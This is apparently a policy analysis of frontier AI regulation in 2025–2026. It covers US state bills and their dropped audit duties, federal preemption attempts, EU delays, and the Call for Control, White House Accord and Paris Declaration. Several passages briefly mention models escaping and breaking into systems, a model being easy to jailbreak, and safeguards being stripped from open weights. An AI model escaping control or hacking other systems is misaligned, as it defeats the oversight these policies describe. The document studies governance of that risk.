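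Developers could also publish a standard record of each model's origin, test results and known weaknesses, and companies that adapt the model could pass the record on. A small business could then find out that its chatbot is a renamed version of a model with a newly discovered flaw. Such records would work equally well for American, Chinese and French models, though they would not deter criminals.

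A duty to shut a model down would be much less useful, because no developer could shut down copies that other people have downloaded. CSIS notes that the newer American state bills have dropped the idea.

Some governments have begun to agree on this approach. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed in November by nine governments and nine companies, promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Its section on developers acknowledges the risk that people will remove safeguards, and that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The signatories include Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral, which both depend on open models, so the declaration is not just an attempt by closed developers to restrain their competitors.

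But neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it, nor did Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Amazon or Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for testing models before release does not yet cover open ones. Stricter promises from countries that are already careful will not make up for these absences. A fairly modest common test would be worth accepting if the Chinese developers then agreed to run it before publishing their next models.

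## Whether national rules compete or converge

A shared test for dangerous models will last only if governments do not relax it to attract companies. Scholars of regulation disagree about the effects of this competition. Some expect every country to end up with weak rules, some expect the strict rules of large markets to spread, and others expect governments to learn from one another's experiments. Frontier AI law is about three years old, which is long enough to start checking these predictions.

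### Weaker, stricter or better rules

Suppose countries A and B each have an AI industry worth 3 points. If only one country has lax rules, both industries move there. Each country with lax rules also causes accidents that subtract 2 points from both countries' totals.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

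Country A does better with lax rules whatever country B does, getting 4 points instead of 3 if B is strict and −1 instead of −2 if B is lax. B is in the same position, so the result is a race to the bottom in which both relax their rules and get −1, although each would have had 3 if both had kept strict rules.

The result depends on how much of the industry would really move. If only half of it did, a country that relaxed its rules would gain 1.5 points of business but lose 2 to accidents, so it would do better to stay strict. With these numbers, the race starts only if more than two-thirds of the industry would move. A government can also remove much of the temptation by applying its rules to every model used in its territory, wherever the developer is based, because developers then can't avoid those rules by moving their head offices.

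In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described cases in which trade made rules stricter. For example, Congress let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers complied rather than give up such a large market, and other states and eventually Congress moved towards California's limits. Vogel called this the California effect. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect, in which the EU makes strict rules for its own market and companies follow them worldwide.

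Both effects depend on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. If a strict rule adds $10 million to the cost of a model, and maintaining a laxer version for other countries costs $15 million, a company will offer the strict version everywhere. This argument applies well to tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe already has the results when it launches in Brazil. But a developer can also withhold a model from a market. In 2024 Meta released some of its Llama models elsewhere but not in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there.

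Laboratory federalism predicts that governments will copy policies that work. Craig Volden found in 2006 that American states providing health insurance for poor children copied states that had reduced the number of uninsured children. It is harder to tell which AI safety laws work, because nobody can count the pandemics a law prevented the way legislators could count uninsured children after a year or two.

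### Evidence from pollution and banking

Strict environmental rules drive away some factories. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties under strict Clean Air Act rules with counties under lenient ones. Over 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the lenient counties, though some of those jobs moved to the lenient counties.

The effect seems smaller between countries. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the research in 1995 and found little evidence that environmental rules had much effect on the competitiveness of American manufacturers, partly because compliance was a small share of their costs. The same may hold for frontier AI. A $3 million set of safety tests would add about 1 percent to the cost of a $280 million training run, although a delay of several months could cost a developer far more than the tests.

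Governments also respond to rivals less predictably than in the payoff table. David Konisky (2007) found that American states both tightened and loosened their enforcement of pollution laws in response to enforcement in competing states. Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer (2008) followed 40 environmental policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. The countries' rules became much more alike, which the researchers attributed to international agreements and contact between governments. They found no noticeable effect from economic competition.

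Banking fits the pessimistic theory better, because money is easier to move abroad than a steelworks. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma (2012) found that banks transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations. Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell (2013) studied banks that lent in eastern Europe and found that those facing tighter restrictions at home tended to lend less carefully abroad, so a strict rule in one country can shift risk to others.

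In the 1980s American and British officials wanted their banks to hold more capital but feared that banks from other countries, especially Japan, would then undercut them. Regulators therefore agreed on a common minimum in the Basel Accord of 1988, which required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Banks later found assets that required little capital under the formula, and the rule did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. A developer could get around a compute threshold in the same way, by looking for dangerous abilities that take little compute to train.

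An AI company's data centres and research teams are hard to move, like factories, but a copy of a model's parameters can cross a border in hours, like bank funds. The evidence from pollution is therefore more relevant to rules on how laboratories train and test their models, while the evidence from banking is more relevant to rules on open-weight releases.

### State laws after the California veto

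SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first and strictest American bill on frontier AI, and it failed. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo outside audits. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, which counts against the view that strict AI rules spread from Brussels.

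OpenAI warned that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so leaving would not exempt a company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests some fear of losing them. But the objection he gave was that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

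Newsom commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside auditor, but they removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

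New York's RAISE Act was cut back in much the same way. The first version required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk, but the final text contains none of these provisions. Illinois, however, kept audits mandatory in its SB 315. Auditors must report where a developer has failed to comply, and can face penalties if they neglect their own duties.

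| Measure | Fate of the audit duty | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Included | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Added, then dropped | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Included, then dropped | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Kept | Approved by June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Included | Far from approval in June 2026 |
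| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Disclosure only | Not approved by June 2026 |

These bills lost their strictest parts on the way to becoming law, as a race to the bottom would predict. But no American state had a frontier AI law before 2025, so regulation has increased overall. The leading laboratories have not left California either. Lobbying explains the dropped duties at least as well as competition between states does, because a company that can persuade legislators to delete an audit does not need to move. The two explanations are hard to separate. Illinois has no leading frontier laboratory to lose, which may have made it easier to keep the audit, but companies may also have lobbied less there.

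After California passed SB 53, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it, which CSIS describes as a "lock-in effect". New York's original bill was stricter than the law it ended up copying. This is the reverse of the California effect, in which a large state's stricter rules spread to others.

Illinois could now raise standards elsewhere. Developers who have their models audited for Illinois could give the same report to regulators in California or Canada at almost no extra cost. The effect depends largely on whether developers have to publish enough of the audit for outsiders to learn from it.

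The states CSIS calls test beds for regulation have been less useful for that purpose than they might look, because legislators in California and New York removed the audit duty before anyone had tried it. The legislators learned which provisions could pass, but not which ones reduce risk. If Illinois enforces its law, researchers can check whether audited companies fix more problems than companies that only publish their plans. The same companies operate in all of these states, so the best comparison would probably be between a company's record before and after its first audit.

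### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt that November, which also failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law.

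Democrats have since joined the effort, on different terms. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and replace them with federal duties much like those the states had already adopted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July a bipartisan group introduced part of the draft as a separate bill on audits and transparency reports.

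Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, but they have not agreed on a federal standard. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to persist after the Democrats' victory in the November elections, though she thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

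Companies have a fair complaint about patchworks of state law, because fifty different reporting forms would cost money without making anyone safer. So far, though, California and New York have nearly the same law. The spillover argument supports a common floor, which would stop Texas from going below the national rule but let Illinois go above it. A federal override would prevent Illinois from setting stricter rules. For car exhaust, Congress compromised by setting one national standard and letting California be stricter. That permission is fragile, since in 2025 Congress voted to cancel California's latest waivers and the state went to court.

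OpenAI asked for a national law the day before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building this law on the consensus in state laws and strengthening CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, noticed that the blueprint covers overriding state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. If Congress acted on the more detailed part first, it could abolish state rules long before a federal regulator could replace them.

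The administration has meanwhile built its own system for reviewing new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it de facto licensing and notes that the government had not published the framework by October. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered, or whether a developer in the scheme could still share its model with a foreign government. Other countries cannot copy or criticise rules they have not seen, and joint testing will be harder if the rules prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

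### Delays in the European Union

European governments worried about competition from the start. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to company codes of conduct, partly to protect the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The proposal failed, but the EU's code of practice for these models came out in July 2025, more than two months late.

That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. It refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The duties for frontier AI stayed on schedule.

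If Europe had to delay something, the high-risk rules were the right choice, because biased hiring software, which they cover, does most of its harm at home. The Commission may have had other reasons, since these rules cover many more European companies and the technical standards for them were late.

The Brussels effect has been partial. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Some companies seem to find it cheaper to prepare one set of documents for several regulators. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a single public document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers regulatory duties such as risk assessment, model reporting and incident response. It is harder to tell whether the EU's rules also changed how companies train and test their models, because many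 companies were already following the practices in the code.

### Nine frameworks with a common core

CSIS made the most detailed comparison of these texts in 2026. The comparison covered the six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the voluntary commitments that 20 companies have made since the Seoul AI summit of 2024, and Anthropic's proposed model law. All nine include duties to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks, and reduce them.

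The EU and the American states differ over models and harms, and the texts also differ in whom they cover. California and New York put duties only on developers, Illinois also covers auditors, and the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computers. CSIS describes this as agreement on how to govern a model but not on what to govern.

Its explanation is "coevolution", meaning that the same people and companies shaped all the texts at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and soon after the veto began chairing a group drafting the EU code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report Newsom commissioned. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did many campaign groups, some of them funded by the same donors. CSIS doubts that Europe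 exported its model, because the first influential text was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which supplied the compute threshold that most state bills still use.

This explanation matches what Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer found for pollution, where contact between governments made rules more alike and economic competition did not. Laura Caroli, one of the two CSIS authors, advises the Socialist group in the European Parliament, so she knows the process firsthand but is not a detached observer.

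The choice of texts affects the result. A duty counts as shared only if all nine texts include it, so the common core cannot be larger than what one developer, Anthropic, proposed. The other eight texts all include security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, and these are not on the list only because Anthropic's proposal omits them. With a different ninth text, there might have been five shared duties.

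The comparison also leaves out every national law outside the EU, including South Korea's, and every Chinese standard. China is present only through companies such as Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was later easy to jailbreak, so signing did not guarantee strong safeguards. No government from Africa, Latin America or South Asia wrote any of the nine texts, so they are evidence of agreement among a few rich places and the companies based there.

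In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a study for the United Nations University, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) compare the UK, South Korea, China and Singapore on self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. They look for what they call a "third way" between fragmented and identical laws, in which countries keep their own rules but can still work together. For instance, a developer could use a standard form to disclose how its system works, and each country could then judge the system by its own principles.

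According to the study, shared vocabulary can hide disagreement because "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. The Chinese word *ānquán*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security". The study's three subjects do not include frontier models, so it can't fill the gap that CSIS left. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid for the study, and a Chinese government research institute supplied the team for China, which is a reason to look for other assessments of Chinese practice before relying on this one. Still, the study recommends a global benchmark for AI safety and joint planning for catastrophic risks, so a project with Chinese money and staff supported common work on dangers that cross borders.

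### The least that everyone accepts

Agreement among nine texts would be strong evidence for the four duties if nine groups had reached it separately. Suppose drafters include a useful duty 80 percent of the time and a useless one 40 percent of the time. A useful duty would then be 512 times as likely as a useless one to appear in all nine texts if nine groups worked independently (2 to the ninth power), but only twice as likely if one group wrote them all. The true ratio is between these figures, and probably much nearer to two, because New York copied California and the same experts advised several of the drafters.

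Legislators dropped audit requirements from the California and New York bills amid industry opposition, though no study had shown that audits fail. The absence of audits from the common core therefore reflects bargaining power. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" of what the participants would accept.

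Companies that already do most of these things still get poor marks. The research group SaferAI rated companies' risk management and gave the highest-scoring company 34 percent. Another group that tracks the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. These graders favour stricter rules and chose their own criteria, so the exact marks mean little. Still, no company did well, which suggests that the four duties are not enough to make a developer safe.

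For some standards, agreement is all that matters. Claussen (2026), in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*, gives the example of USB cables and bank cards, which work everywhere because countries adopted one design. Agreement is not enough for a safety test, because a weak test is still weak if every country adopts it.

The four duties are still worth having as a minimum. A regulator can enforce a written framework more easily than good intentions, and a published one lets outsiders compare companies. But all four are procedures. A developer could write a framework, publish it, assess its model and reduce the risk slightly, and still have a model that is far too dangerous to release. None of the four sets a limit on acceptable risk, which is the part of a standard that countries most need to agree on when the harm crosses borders.

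### What governments and companies signed in 2026

After the escapes and break-ins of that summer, governments and companies issued several statements on which standards countries should share. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

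Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed that version, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

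Norway and the Emirates disagree profoundly about what people may say in public, but the Call contains no content rules, so it does not ask either to change its position. This is good evidence that governments can agree on testing and reporting without first agreeing about speech. The presence of Kenya and South Africa also partly answers the complaint that poorer countries have no voice. The Call asks for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation to be available in every region, but it names no source of money for this.

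OpenAI's own plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same day, asks the United States to lead work on common standards, particularly for AI that helps build its successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three subjects for these standards: measuring how much research AI does by itself, deciding which automated work needs immediate human review, and classifying incidents by severity. CAISI and other national bodies would develop the standards, and governments would decide whether to adopt them.

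OpenAI's proposal excludes "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", although in 2023 the company advocated licences for the most powerful models. The proposal is useful for measurement, where common methods matter most, but it leaves every government free to ignore the results. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went a little further. It offers a starting point for shared safety standards and accepts that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

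The American government preferred promises from companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems;
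2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though its text allows that laws might make sense later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the Accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that companies were already accepting responsibility. Because they interpreted the same short document so differently, it probably settles little about what comes next.

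The Accord had no dates until the companies agreed to some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

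Lobbying helped to remove the outside audit from the California and New York bills, and the Accord brings it back as a voluntary promise. Under the Accord, however, the auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it, and no government has a right to see the findings, which limits who can act on them.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November commits governments and companies to publish the harmless parts of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public collection of testing tools and results. Developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models still under their control, including during training. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses a border, and offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

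Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed in Paris after staying out of the Call. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission had joined the Call but did not sign in Paris. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration. The Government of the Netherlands also lists Microsoft, which is not part of the Accord, as a signatory.

The Paris text is less demanding of developers than the Call. The Call proposes mandatory testing before release, while developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". No company signed the Call and nine signed in Paris, so softer wording may have been needed to win their support, although nobody seems to have asked companies to sign the Call.

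| Text | Who agreed | What should be common | What stays with each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 or 21 countries and the president of the European Commission | Testing before release, independent evaluation, sharing of incident reports | Thresholds and penalties, at least until a new institution exists |
| OpenAI's proposal | OpenAI alone | Measurements, triggers for human review, incident categories | Whether to adopt any of it |
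| White House Accord | President Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight at each company | Any decision to turn the promises into law |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Evaluation methods, a format for results, early warnings | The safety standards themselves and their enforcement |

All four texts leave countries free to write their own content rules, and none sets a level of danger at which a release must stop. The Call comes closest. It describes states meeting when a model crosses a threshold, but it does not specify the threshold or what the states would do at the meeting. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company appears in the texts. China's agreement with the United States to exchange warnings about incidents is the only commitment discussed here that both leading AI powers have made.

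### How a voluntary promise can become binding

None of these four texts is legally enforceable by itself. The binding rules are still the EU's AI Act, South Korea's law and US state laws, which apply to foreign developers only when they do business in those markets.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable if a company includes it in its framework. For example, if Google wrote the Accord's outside audit into its framework and then skipped the audit, California could seek a penalty. Companies can avoid this by keeping the promise out of their frameworks, so it will be worth checking in 2027 which of the six have included it. If a federal law overrode SB 53 without imposing a similar duty, the audits would be voluntary even for companies that had included them.
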